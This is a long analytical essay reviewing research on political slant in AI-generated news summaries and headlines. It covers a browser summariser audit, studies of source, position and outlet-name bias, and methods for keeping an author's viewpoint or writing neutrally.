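The browsers softened 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. All three had this gap, and none had a gap nearly as large for Democrats. A conservative could reasonably suspect that the browsers tone down praise for Republicans and let criticism of them stand.

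Xia and colleagues looked for other explanations by reading 20 articles and their 60 summaries, and noticed that praise was generally easier to remove than criticism. Writers often convey praise through a warm tone or favourable quotations, whereas criticism tends to be the substance of the article, so a summary of a report on a senator's failings has to mention them.

They also noticed that hostility to Republicans tended to be an article's only theme, while hostility to Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, where a summariser could easily drop it. In the full data, 27% of articles hostile to Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, but only 14% of articles hostile to Republicans were also favourable to Democrats.

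These explanations are sensible, but they probably don't account for the whole gap. If praise were simply easier to remove, the browsers should have softened praise for Democrats much more often than criticism of them, and the rates were almost equal (34.9% and 33.3%). The point about side themes could explain why criticism of Democrats was unusually easy to remove. But the overlap looks too small to do all the work. Suppose the browsers treated the parties identically, softening a share *m* of the hostile articles that also praised the other party and a share *s* of the rest. Then

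0.27*m* + 0.73*s* = 0.333 (hostile to Democrats)

0.14*m* + 0.86*s* = 0.226 (hostile to Republicans)

The solution is *m* ≈ 0.93 and *s* ≈ 0.11, so the browsers would have had to soften 93% of the mixed articles and only 11% of the others, which is hard to believe. Hostility can also be a side theme in an article that praises nobody, so side themes may explain more of the asymmetry than this calculation suggests. Still, Xia and colleagues say only that the source articles explain the asymmetry "at least partially", which seems about right.

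All three browsers summarised the same articles, so the articles can't explain why Edge behaved so differently from the other two. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and Chrome softened 28%, but their rates on left-leaning articles were close, at 34% and 30%. Extreme articles don't explain Edge's higher rate on right-leaning articles either. GPT-5.2 labelled 199 articles far right and only 15 far left, and a far-right article has more room to move toward the centre. But even if Edge softened all 199, it must also have softened at least 48% of the milder right-leaning articles.

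Xia and colleagues compared 15 sets of summaries to see what Edge was doing. In one set, Comet wrote that an article "argues that blaming Trump" for something was misleading. Edge wrote, more mildly, that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible and argued that a critic had oversimplified key facts. Another clue is that Edge, which usually opens with the phrase "clear, concise summary", wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" in 3.5% of cases. It did so for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans (about 55 summaries) and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats (about 14).

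That is a small number of summaries, and articles praising Republicans may have been more opinionated. But the result fits the softening rates, and Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content. Microsoft doesn't disclose how Edge's summariser works, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause is an instruction, the model's training or something else.

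### Unequal rates and the overall balance

Hostile articles outnumbered favourable ones five to one, so the summaries as a whole were not much worse for Republicans than the articles were, despite the softening rates.

The average browser softened 41.2% of the 835 articles favourable to Republicans (about 344) and 22.6% of the 4,203 articles hostile to them (about 950), so it softened about 606 more hostile articles than favourable ones. For Democrats, it softened about 711 hostile articles and 262 favourable ones, a difference of 449. Softening therefore helped both parties, and it helped Republicans slightly more, even though the browser softened articles favourable to them at a higher rate than hostile ones.

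The full balance also has to include neutral articles that gained a stance. The average stance toward a party is

average stance = (positive texts − negative texts) / all texts.

For Republicans in the source articles, this is (835 − 4,203) / 13,777 = −0.244. The label counts in the audit give these averages, where the gap is the stance toward Democrats minus the stance toward Republicans:

| | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
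|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right leaning (−2 to 2) | −0.019 | −0.063 | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| Stance toward Democrats (−1 to 1) | −0.100 | −0.059 | −0.069 | −0.071 |
| Stance toward Republicans (−1 to 1) | −0.244 | −0.211 | −0.207 | −0.199 |
| Gap in Democrats' favour | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.138 | 0.128 |

The summaries were more favourable to both parties than the articles were, but the gap between the parties hardly changed. Chrome and Comet narrowed it slightly. Edge widened it by 0.008, the equivalent of moving one article in 125 by one step on the scale.

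Edge's left–right average moved further, by 0.044 to the left, which is equivalent to one article in every 23 moving one step. Most political news is neutral, which pulls any average towards zero, but the change was considerable among texts that did lean. The articles included about 1.2 left-leaning texts for each right-leaning one. The ratio was 1.7 to 1 in Edge's summaries and 1.1 to 1 in Chrome's and Comet's. More articles were favourable to Republicans than to Democrats (835 to 752), but more of Edge's summaries were favourable to Democrats (630 to 470). The conservative complaint therefore has a real basis in Edge's summaries, but little in the overall balance of Chrome's or Comet's.

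These totals cover a mix of news that no one person reads. The audit took about as many articles from Fox News as from CNN, but many people read only one of them. A conservative who reads right-leaning outlets in Edge will find much of the conservative politics missing from the summaries, and removing a lot of criticism of Republicans from other people's summaries doesn't make up for that.

Summaries can preserve the balance of the original articles without being neutral. GPT-5.2 classified 30.5% of the articles as hostile to Republicans and 15.5% as hostile to Democrats, and the browsers' summaries kept most of that difference. Slanted reporting may explain some of the difference, and events may explain some too, since the articles came from a period that included Donald Trump's criminal trial and his return to office.

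### Changes in the other direction

Some summaries moved away from the centre, usually toward the outlet's politics. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% got a left-leaning summary and almost none got a right-leaning one.

The browsers were also more likely to soften an article that went against its outlet's politics. They softened 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those in centrist outlets. For left-leaning articles, the figures were 45% in right-leaning outlets and 41% in centrist ones. The browsers were therefore especially likely to soften articles that may be unusual and valuable because of where they appear, such as a liberal column in a conservative paper.

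The outlet's name could be influencing the model. A browser's summariser also has access to the whole page, including links and videos, and this material sometimes gets into the summary. Xia and colleagues examined 144 summary sentences that they couldn't verify from the article and traced 19 of them to something else on the page. A headline for another story might add its slant to the summary as well as its facts.

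But they also suggest that the articles themselves may differ. A Fox News report that GPT-5.2 labels neutral may have a faint conservative lean that becomes obvious only when a summary condenses it into a paragraph. Labelling mistakes could also produce part of the pattern. A right-leaning label from GPT-5.2 is more likely to be wrong on a CNN article than on a Fox News article. If the article's label is wrong, a correct label on the summary would make it look as if the summary had softened the article's slant.

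Fear is another exception. The browsers toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added it to 2.3% of the others. They toned down fear in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and added it to 11.7% of the others. On immigration, they added fear to 22% of the articles that had none and reduced it in 17% of the articles that had some. They also added fear at a higher rate than they reduced it in articles on crime and on Israel and the Middle East, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

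The cause seems to be compression. A 20-paragraph MSNBC article quoted both sides and gave detailed arithmetic on whether the government would send people "DOGE dividend checks", a share of the savings from Trump's cost-cutting programme. The summaries opened with the statement that the cheques were almost certainly not coming. Another article began with firefighters having brought a fire under control, then explained how it started. The summaries put the outbreak first, which would make the story more frightening even if all the facts were right.

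Compression can also change who appears to be making a claim. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, and misattribution was the most common error in the sample that Xia and colleagues read closely. In one article, a single rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would carry out raids in Chicago before dawn. Local officials said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed the advocate's prediction to both advocates and officials, so her or his figures appeared to have official backing. An error like this can make a summary sound more neutral, because claims from officials sound less partisan than claims from advocates.

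### The outlets that the browsers refused

Xia and colleagues also considered two sites on the right, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, even though the articles were accessible. On Breitbart pages, Comet replied that the user's or organisation's settings prevented access.

Xia and colleagues don't identify why the browsers refused the sites. The cause could be a list of sites that the companies consider unreliable, or some arrangement about the use of the sites' content. They mention no left-leaning outlet that the browsers refused, but their sample probably included no left-wing equivalent of Breitbart. MSNBC was the furthest left, with a rating of −6.4, and Fox News was the furthest right, at 8.0. It isn't yet clear whether the browsers refuse right-wing sites in particular or fringe sites in general, but it would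 be easy to find out by testing them on a set of far-left sites.

The refusals also limit what the softening rates can show. The audit contains no strongly partisan Breitbart articles, which would have been a severe test of whether the browsers move news to the centre. The summary button doesn't work for Breitbart readers, and no measure of slant in summaries can capture that.

### Warranted criticism

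The main objection to softening is that some news ought to be critical. On average, the browsers removed the hostile stance from about 950 articles on Republicans and 711 on Democrats. Some of those articles were probably unfair, but others may have reported that a politician had lied or that a policy had failed, in which case the criticism was the substance of the report. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) makes the related point that summaries may lose morally charged words, which carry a journalist's judgement of events.

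Edge's summary of the article about Trump weakened a judgement without removing it. In Comet's summary, the author argued that blaming Trump was misleading. In Edge's, the author still argued against a critic, but only about oversimplified facts, and the question of blame seemed more open. If the article had good evidence, Edge's readers get a weaker form of its finding. They also get less warning of its slant, because an article that openly argues for Trump is easier to discount than one that seems to weigh the question. Xia and colleagues acknowledge both problems, noting that a journalist's emphasis and tone can convey how urgent an event is, and that some scholars think open judgements make a journalist's biases easier to see.

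Defenders of softening can reply that most criticism survived. More than three-quarters of the articles hostile to Republicans had summaries that were also hostile, as did two-thirds of those hostile to Democrats, and Xia and colleagues found that substantive criticism tended to remain. The browsers removed anger much more effectively, and readers can usually do without it. A summary can report, without angry language, that an inquiry found a minister had misled parliament.

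Defenders can also point out that partisan news increases hostility between parties and that a constant stream of negative stories leads many people to avoid the news altogether. Someone who would never open an article from the other side might read a calmer version of it. Feroz and Kunst (2026) found in *Can AI Debias the News?* that conservatives trusted liberal headlines more after a language model reframed them, though merely replacing emotive words with milder ones made no difference.

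This defence works well for Comet's sentence about the Trump article, which kept the claim and attributed it to the author. It works less well for Edge's sentence, which also kept an argument but was calmer partly because it made the author's claim milder. If GPT-5.2 labelled a summary like Edge's closer to neutral than its article, the change would count as softening whether the author's claim was a partisan excuse or a well-supported finding.

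## The view that slant comes from the source and from shortening

A summary can lean towards one party even if the model that wrote it has no political leaning. News articles are often slanted, and a faithful summary will keep some of that slant. A summary also leaves out most of the article, and what remains can be more one-sided than the whole. On this view, these two causes account for most of the slant in AI summaries, so there is little need to look for a party preference in the model.

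Suppose a reporter who likes the Ashby wage increase includes all eight facts, four for each side, but puts the raises, the rents and the restaurant jobs first. A program that copies the first three facts will produce a summary with three facts for the supporters and none for the opponents, although its rule has nothing to do with politics. If a rival newspaper opens with the job losses, the packaging plant and the price rises, the same program will be just as one-sided in the other direction.

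On this view, the direction of the slant should follow the source. A model that favoured one party would instead push articles from both sides the same way. Evidence from browser summaries partly supports this view. Xia and colleagues found that summaries of neutral articles usually drifted toward the outlet's leaning when they drifted at all.

### The top of the article

Reporters learn to put the most important facts first and the background last, an arrangement called the inverted pyramid. *When Less Is Enough* (2026), a study of Bengali news, reports that the first two paragraphs held the most relevant content in 68% of articles, and that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote its best headlines when given only the first paragraph.

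In political news, that order depends on the reporter's judgement, so a summariser that relies on the opening will pick up both the reporter's angle and the loaded words that cluster there.

Models seem to rely slightly more on the opening of a source than on the rest. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models on 1,000 interviews from CNN and NPR. They cut each transcript into thirds and scored how closely the summary matched each third in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. GPT-3.5's summaries averaged 0.840 for the opening, 0.823 for the middle and 0.820 for the end. All four models' summaries matched the opening best, but the differences were small. They called a summary biased if its score for the opening was more than 0.05 above its score for the middle, and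 only 4.0% to 6.1% of the summaries were.

Interviews are a useful test because they don't follow the inverted pyramid, and a guest may say the most newsworthy thing in the last minute. The models' tendency to draw on the opening was slight in interviews. When summaries of ordinary news stick closely to the top of the article, the main reason is probably that the reporter put the most important information there.

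Order can also matter when one summary covers several articles. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, grouped 120 American news articles on abortion into threes, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each group six times, once for every possible order, with an instruction to represent all sides fairly. Ma compared each summary with its three source articles using BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context.

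The summaries were most similar to whichever article came first, with no significant difference between the second and third. The effect of position was modest, explaining about 7% of the variation in similarity for the supportive and neutral articles and 4% for the opposed ones. It was significant on only one of Ma's three measures. Simple word overlap mostly showed the same pattern, but not significantly, and a test of factual consistency showed no sign of it.

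*When Bigger Isn't Better* tested four orders on 13 open models and found no significant effect of order. The two results may not conflict, because Ma measured which article a summary resembled, while the larger study mainly measured how evenly the whole summary treated left, centre and right. The two studies also used different models.

Evidence from newer models is also mixed. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier evidence had more influence than later evidence in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position hardly mattered once a model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Neither paper studied news summaries, and a summary button may not give the model time for long reasoning.

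### Which outlets the model reads

If the first article has extra influence, so does the search engine that ranks the articles. A chatbot answering a news question may also see only a few outlets. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week. Google News showed about 20 outlets per topic, compared with 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 for GPT-4o mini, though Gemini's shortfall could be due to chance. Claude and GPT chose outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini chose slightly more left-leaning ones. Telling the models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing made no significant difference. However, in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models fixed search results on the 2026 midterm elections and found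 that a stored memory of the user as a Republican moved their citations to the right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that an Icelandic assistant's citations also leaned right. Of the citations that could be matched to a survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences.

The reasons for these choices can have little to do with politics. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from BBC reports. Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did, probably in part because the BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles. When the questions were in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries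 vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian study of more than 17,000 search results. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. Overviews on political issues were fuller but often lacked prominent links to their sources. Neither study measured left–right slant, but a dispute over access to articles could easily determine whose framing a summary starts from.

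### The outlet's name

An outlet's name can affect a model even when the article stays the same. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) gave models American political news under nine outlet names, three each from the left, centre and right. The left-leaning outlets were the Associated Press, the *Guardian* and *HuffPost*, and the right-leaning ones were Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and Breitbart.

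Their main test was labelling. A model read an article and called it left (−1), centre (0) or right (1), first with no outlet name and then with each of the nine. For an outlet *o* and an article *a*, the shift is

d(o, a) = label with the outlet's name − label without it.

If a model rates the Ashby article centrist (0), then rates the same text right-leaning (1) when it carries Breitbart's name, the shift is 1. Averaging the shifts over all articles gives the outlet's overall effect. The average would be zero for every outlet if the names didn't affect the model's ratings.

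Park and Kim combine the size and direction of these shifts in a score called SIPS, short for source-induced prediction shift:

SIPS = √((AS² + AC²) / 2)

AS, or absolute sensitivity, is the average size of the shifts in either direction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. AC, or agreement coherence, checks the direction. For each article, it is the share of the three outlet groups that moved the label as their reputation would suggest, which means left for left-leaning outlets, right for right-leaning ones, and by no more than 0.3 for centrist ones. AC is then averaged over the articles. These are the results on 4,500 articles:

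| Model | AS | AC | SIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.439 | 0.605 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.426 | 0.525 | 0.478 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.387 |

For Qwen, the formula gives √((0.439² + 0.605²) / 2) = 0.529. GPT-4.1 changed its labels less than the other models did, but when it changed them, the direction usually matched the outlet's reputation.

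The scores look worse than they are, because a model unaffected by names would still score about 0.24. Its AS would be 0, but it would pass the check for centrist outlets, so its AC would be 1/3 and its SIPS would be √((0 + 1/9) / 2). All six models score clearly above 0.24, but their distance from that baseline is a better guide to the problem than their distance from zero.

Within the Qwen and Llama families, SIPS rose almost linearly with model size, though GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than the full GPT-4.1. Models also scored higher after alignment tuning, which trains them on instructions and human preferences. A plausible reason is that larger and better-trained models link newspapers to their political sides more reliably. Better models might therefore be more prone to this problem, at least until their developers train against it.

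Even invented outlet names could shift the models' labels. Park and Kim made some names by combining parts of real ones (such as "Millennial Times") and got others by asking GPT-4.1 for names that sounded partisan. Qwen's labels moved 0.28 to the left for the combined left-wing names and 0.445 to the right for the combined right-wing ones. GPT-4.1's left-wing names had a weaker effect, and Phi-4's labels barely moved for the right-wing ones. An outlet's reputation also mattered. The Associated Press's name hardly moved the labels, perhaps because the ratings site AllSides classed it as neutral until 2022 and much of the models' training text reflects that.

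Park and Kim also had models summarise 450 articles under different outlet names, and measured how often each summary mentioned people and organisations positively, negatively or neutrally. Compared with summaries written without an outlet name, the share of negative mentions changed by 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share of positive mentions by 5 to 8. Some of this change came from slight randomness in the models' writing, which would make even two summaries under the same name differ.

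Changes in sentiment don't show which party gained, either. When Park and Kim ran a political classifier on the summaries, Gemma's shifted toward the named outlet's political leaning, but not every model's did. Five human annotators then labeled the political leaning of summaries of ten articles, and four of them gave summaries of the same article different labels more often than matching ones. Llama sometimes ignored the instruction and added a note that the article's stance didn't match the outlet's.

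This partly fits the view that slant comes from the source. The same model moves left for *HuffPost* and right for Fox News, which a Democratic or Republican partisan wouldn't do. But the text of the article never changed, so the difference must have come from the model's own associations with the outlet's name. In labelling, the effect was strongest for articles with little slant of their own, which could explain part of the drift in browser summaries of neutral articles.

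### What shortening does by itself

Shortening can make a lean more obvious even if the program picks facts at random. If the Ashby reporter swaps one of the opponents' facts for another that helps the supporters, the article has five facts for the supporters and three for the opponents. Of the 56 possible three-fact summaries, 10 contain only supporters' facts and 30 contain two of them. A random summary will therefore lean towards the supporters 71% of the time, and 18% of the time it will have nothing from the opponents. On average, 62.5% of the facts in the summaries favour the supporters, the same as in the article, but a reader who sees only one summary may get a more slanted account.

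The summaries that Pastorino and Moosavi studied are the most heavily shortened in this literature, each reducing a whole BBC article to one sentence. They collected 15,499 summaries from 27 systems and had three OpenAI models vote on whether each was framed. A linguist then labelled 320 of them, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The models' votes agreed fairly well with the experts' labels (0.62, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

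The experts' labels also allowed a correction. When the models voted that a summary was framed, the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. When the models voted that it wasn't, the experts still found framing in 16.3% of cases. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each summary as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary, depending on the vote. If *F* summaries get a "framed" vote and *N* do not, then

framing rate = (0.778*F* + 0.163*N*) / (*F* + *N*).

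If the models' votes label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the rate is (0.778 × 60 + 0.163 × 40) / 100 = 53.2%, almost the same as the rate of about 53% for human-written summaries of political news. If they label 80 as framed, the rate is 65.5%. Nearly all of the larger systems were above the human rate on political news, and many were above it on health and science, where human writers framed 31% of their summaries.

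A weakness of the correction is that the human rate depends on the same two weights, even though the experts labelled only summaries written by models. If the voting models make different mistakes on human writing, the gap could be larger or smaller than it looks. The systems are also old, with GPT-4 among the most capable. The labels record only whether framing is present, so a system could have a high rate because its framing helps Democrats, because it helps Republicans, or because the system often uses the word "scandal".

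Shortening also seems unlikely to have caused the extra framing. The framed texts were longer on average than the others (147 words against 83), although the link between length and framing was weak. If shortening were the main problem, the shortest texts should have been framed most often.

Alessa and colleagues instead measured changes in sentiment, which they call "framing". They had GPT-4o mini label each source text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases overall, but that figure includes summaries of Amazon product reviews. For the CNN and NPR interviews, it changed in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the summary.

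Most of these changes cancelled out. With GPT-3.5, 13.1% of the interviews went from positive or negative to neutral, and 11.5% went from neutral to positive or negative. Only 0.2% switched between positive and negative. Careless shortening would produce changes in both directions, since a summary might drop the angry part of one interview and keep little but the angry part of another. An unreliable labeller would also produce them when a text is borderline. Either way, there is little sign of a consistent shift in one direction, except that neutral interviews turned negative about three times as often as they turned positive.

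### What the model treats as important

*What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models rank information consistently when they summarise, rather than choosing facts at random. The study had models summarise each document at several fixed lengths and counted how often each piece of information appeared. If a model keeps a fact in even the shortest summary, it presumably ranks that fact highly. The models' rankings were very different from those of older summarisation systems, and models from the same family were more alike than models of the same size.

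This complicates the argument about shortening. If every language model ranks the importance of facts in a consistent way, shortening will favour the same kinds of facts each time, and the slants won't average out. The ranking doesn't have to be political to have political effects. In Ashby, a model that ranked official forecasts above everything else would keep the budget office's figure on job losses, which helps the opponents of a left-wing policy. In an article on pollution limits, the official forecast might be the number of lives saved, and the same ranking would help the other side. Whether such rankings favour one party overall depends on which kinds of facts each party usually relies on, and Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

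A company's products may also share a slant, since many of them run on related models. A reader who checks one summary against another from the same model family may therefore miss the slant, because both may reflect the same choices.

### The Springfield headlines

Newsrooms already use language models to suggest headlines, which are the shortest summaries most readers see. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) tested five models on coverage of Donald Trump's false claim, made in a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Each model wrote headlines for reports from 14 outlets across the political spectrum, including local papers and *The Haitian Times*. The instruction had 12 versions, some of which asked for a "clear, unbiased" headline.

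The researchers scored each headline's partisanship by placing it on a line between typical left-leaning and right-leaning wording. The scores of the models' headlines had a correlation of 0.758 with those of the originals, so the original scores could account for about 57% of the variation in the models' scores. The models made the lean significantly stronger in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash strengthened it most often, at 5.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, at 0.5%. In one example, the original headline said that Trump had shared falsehoods at the debate, and the model's version added that he had spread "viral misinformation" and that the moderators had checked his statements.

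These results support the idea that slant comes from the source. A model with a strong party preference should have reversed more headlines from the side it disliked, or at least toned them down enough to weaken the correlation. But this was one story about one false claim, and even many conservative outlets might want a cautious headline for it. The models might behave differently on a wage vote, where both sides have true facts to choose from.

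The models also changed things that the partisanship score doesn't measure well. All five mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did and used the word "migrant" less. "Haitian" is more precise and doesn't obviously help either party, but it turns a story about a politician's false statement into one that is partly about an ethnic group. Raman and colleagues worry about this most when the headline doesn't correct the claim.

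Of the headlines, 53.3% said outright that the claim was false, 28.2% cast doubt on it indirectly, for example by reporting that officials denied it, and 18.5% did neither. Some in the last group repeated the claim as if it might be true, which would be a serious failure. Others only alluded to it, such as one about a mayor in another Ohio town who said the town was managing its growing Haitian population. Counting both as failures to correct the claim makes the 18.5% hard to interpret.

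### How much the source can explain

The source explains the direction of slant fairly well. Partisan headlines mostly kept the same slant, and outlet names shifted models' output both left and right. It makes sense to check the article for slant before blaming the model for a left-leaning summary.

But the source can't explain why two writers summarize the same article differently. The larger systems in Pastorino and Moosavi's data framed political news more often than the human writers did, although both worked from the same BBC reports. In the summaries of the South African meat story, the model wrote of a "growing scandal" and the human writer did not. The word "scandal" may have come from the BBC's report, but even then the difference comes from the writer, because the model kept the word and the human left it out.

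Training seems to account for some of the framing. Pastorino and Moosavi found that systems trained on the BBC's own one-sentence summaries framed less than the same systems without that training, probably by 8 to 19 percentage points. Both versions were shortening BBC articles, so the difference is hard to attribute to the source or to shortening. Browsers added fear to some calm articles, which may be a similar habit of style. Neither finding shows whether the systems prefer one party.

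There is also some evidence of political slant that the source and shortening don't explain. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the small Qwen models and the Llama models leaned in opposite directions, and the summaries generally gave centrist views too little space. Shortening might explain the lack of centrist views, since mild sentences are easy to cut. It doesn't explain the opposite leans, because the models summarised the same articles. The articles also don't explain why Edge softened right-leaning news far more often than Chrome did. The models and the products built on them therefore seem to add slant of their own, which differs between them. This is evidence against the claim that slant comes entirely from the source, and against the claim that AI as a whole favours Democrats.

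Researchers could separate the two causes by rewriting the source. They could take the Ashby article, make one version that opens with the raises and another that opens with the job losses, and have a model summarise each version 1,000 times. Let *m* be the model's own tendency to favour the supporters and *s* the effect of the opening. Then

share favouring supporters, raises first = *m* + *s*

share favouring supporters, job losses first = *m* − *s*

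If the shares came out at 80% and 30%, *m* would be 55% and *s* would be 25 points. The opening would matter a great deal, but the model would be only 5 points from an even split. Even those 5 points might not be political, because 31,000 raises could be bigger news than 1,200 lost jobs. The researchers would need many such articles, with the bigger fact favoring the left in half and the right in the rest.

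## What a fair summary should preserve

Two readers could accept every figure in the browser audit and know where a slant came from, yet still disagree about whether the summariser should have removed it. When Edge softens a Fox News article, a reader who wants calmer news will see an improvement, but one who wants to know what Fox published will see a distortion.

The two readers have different standards for a fair summary. A summary could keep the author's point of view, describe the event in neutral words, or give each political side its own account. Researchers have built systems to meet each standard, mostly with small models and American news.

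### Keeping the author's point of view

Someone who reads only the summary of an article should come away knowing roughly what the author thinks. *P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues for this standard and against "de-biasing" summaries. If a program summarises an angry column in mild terms, readers will be misled about the column even if every sentence in the summary is true. The standard is also practical, because summaries are judged against the original article and nobody has to decide where the political centre is.

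Liu and colleagues had six systems, including GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, summarise 500 articles. A classifier labelled each article and summary as left, centre or right. More than half of the summaries received a different label from their article, and about a quarter moved to a partisan extreme.

That figure is probably too high. The same classifier labelled human-written summaries differently from the original articles for 57% of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 61% of BBC ones. For 38% of the BBC articles, the label changed from left to right. People summarising the BBC's news are unlikely to reverse its politics that often. The classifier was trained on American political news and was probably mislabelling single British sentences. In the browser audit, which used newer models and a better labeller, the softened articles and the neutral ones that gained a leaning together make up only about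 15% of the total.

The system that Liu and colleagues built, also called P^3SUM, tries to hold the leaning steady while it writes. Instead of writing one word after another, it uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise in place of the whole summary and cleans it up over 1,000 steps. At each step, the classifier reads the draft and the system adjusts it:

adjusted draft = draft + λ × gradient

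The gradient is the direction of change that most increases the classifier's confidence that the draft shares the article's leaning, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. If the article leans right and the draft reads as centrist, the adjustment makes right-leaning words a little more likely.

Liu and colleagues count a success when the article and the summary get the same label:

| Success rate | American political news | CNN and *Daily Mail* | BBC |
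|---|---|---|---|
| P^3SUM | 54.4% | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Best rival system | 53.5% | 48.7% | 53.2% |
| P^3SUM without the classifier's steering | 33.7% | 39.5% | 52.4% |

The steering clearly works on American news, but the system still fails almost half the time. The evaluation also unfairly favors the system, because the same classifier steers and scores the summaries.

A summary can share an article's political leaning without making the same point. In one of the printed examples, a centrist article described the divided country and the many difficulties that Joe Biden would face as president. P^3SUM's summary reported only that election returns and exit polls revealed sharp differences between groups of voters. The classifier labelled the summary centrist, so it counts as a success, even though it leaves out Biden and his difficulties.

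*News is More than a Collection of Facts* aims for summaries that preserve the author's moral language. If a reporter quotes campaigners' fierce condemnation of an American climate plan, a summary saying that they "criticized" the plan is accurate but loses the force of their words. The study compared five ways of prompting a model on 60 articles. In the most successful practical method, a second model, trained on human annotations, listed an article's morally charged words, and the summariser was asked to keep as many as it could. Eight media and communication experts rated how well the summaries preserved the moral framing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 2.83 with a plain request for a summary and 3.96 with the word list. Crowd workers' ratings rose less, from 3.15 to 3.40.

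Asking a summariser to preserve an author's slant can lead it to add its own. When the summariser had to find the charged words by itself, nearly a quarter of the experts' comments were about moral language it had added to neutral passages.

It isn't always clear whose view a summary preserves. Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the charged words. A summary that keeps charged words from campaigners' quotations preserves the campaigners' judgement, which the reporter may not share.

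The main objection to fidelity is that a faithful summary also preserves the faults of a bad article, so a summary of a smear repeats the smear. The study acknowledges that preserving moral framing could reinforce stereotypes, and proposes showing readers a neutral summary next to the framed one.

### Neutral wording

The first reason to use neutral wording is that some readers see only one version of a story. News aggregators can show them several outlets' articles side by side, but Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuS* that readers must then spot the framing themselves. The researchers wanted a program to do this instead.

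Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides. Each set contains a left, a centre and a right article on the same event, plus a neutral roundup by AllSides' own writers. The researchers trained a version of BART to produce the roundup from the three articles.

The researchers noticed that headlines concentrate an article's framing. After a shooting in Portland, the left-leaning headline referred to a "suspect" in the killing of a "right-wing protester", while the right-leaning one referred to an "Antifa-supporting gunman" and his "victim". They therefore trained the model to write a neutral headline first, which then influences every word of the summary. They also shuffled the three articles so that the model wouldn't learn a pattern from their order.

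To measure framing, they used a dictionary in which people had rated words for valence (how positive or negative a word is) and arousal (how strongly it stirs the reader), both from 0 to 1. The program ignores any word that also appears in the AllSides roundup. From the rest, it keeps words with a valence below 0.35 or above 0.65, then adds up their arousal:

framing score = sum of arousal(*w*), for each remaining word *w*

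Suppose the roundup for the Ashby wage vote says the city may lose 1,200 jobs, and a model writes that the "mandate" will "destroy" them. If "mandate" has a valence of 0.5, it doesn't count. If "destroy" has a valence of 0.1 and an arousal of 0.8, it adds 0.8 to the score. The score ignores the roundup's own words because even a neutral report of a bombing has to use words like "killed".

As a check on the score, annotators from outside the United States compared 50 pairs of summaries and chose the more biased one in each. The score matched their choices 80% of the time.

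The source articles averaged 10.40 on this measure, and the summaries from the headline-first model averaged 2.53. Some of that drop must come from length, because the score is a sum and a longer text has more words to count. Without the headline step, the same model scored 2.85, so writing the headline first helped only slightly. It may also have made the summaries somewhat less accurate. The score on an automatic check of whether the articles supported the summary fell from 58.5% to 46.0%. In one printed example, the House Judiciary Committee had requested documents from people close to Donald Trump, but the neutral summary named the Intelligence Committee.

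The most useful finding was that the two systems with by far the worst framing scores, 7.51 and 8.61, also invented the most content. Both had been trained on other researchers' data to combine several articles. One article reported that Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story and the media's coverage of it. The summary added a series of tweets, absent from the sources, in which he said that the "fake news media is working overtime". Lee and colleagues had assumed that framing came from the articles, but here the summariser made up both the facts and the slant. Today's models invent much less, but an ordinary accuracy check can also catch this kind of slant.

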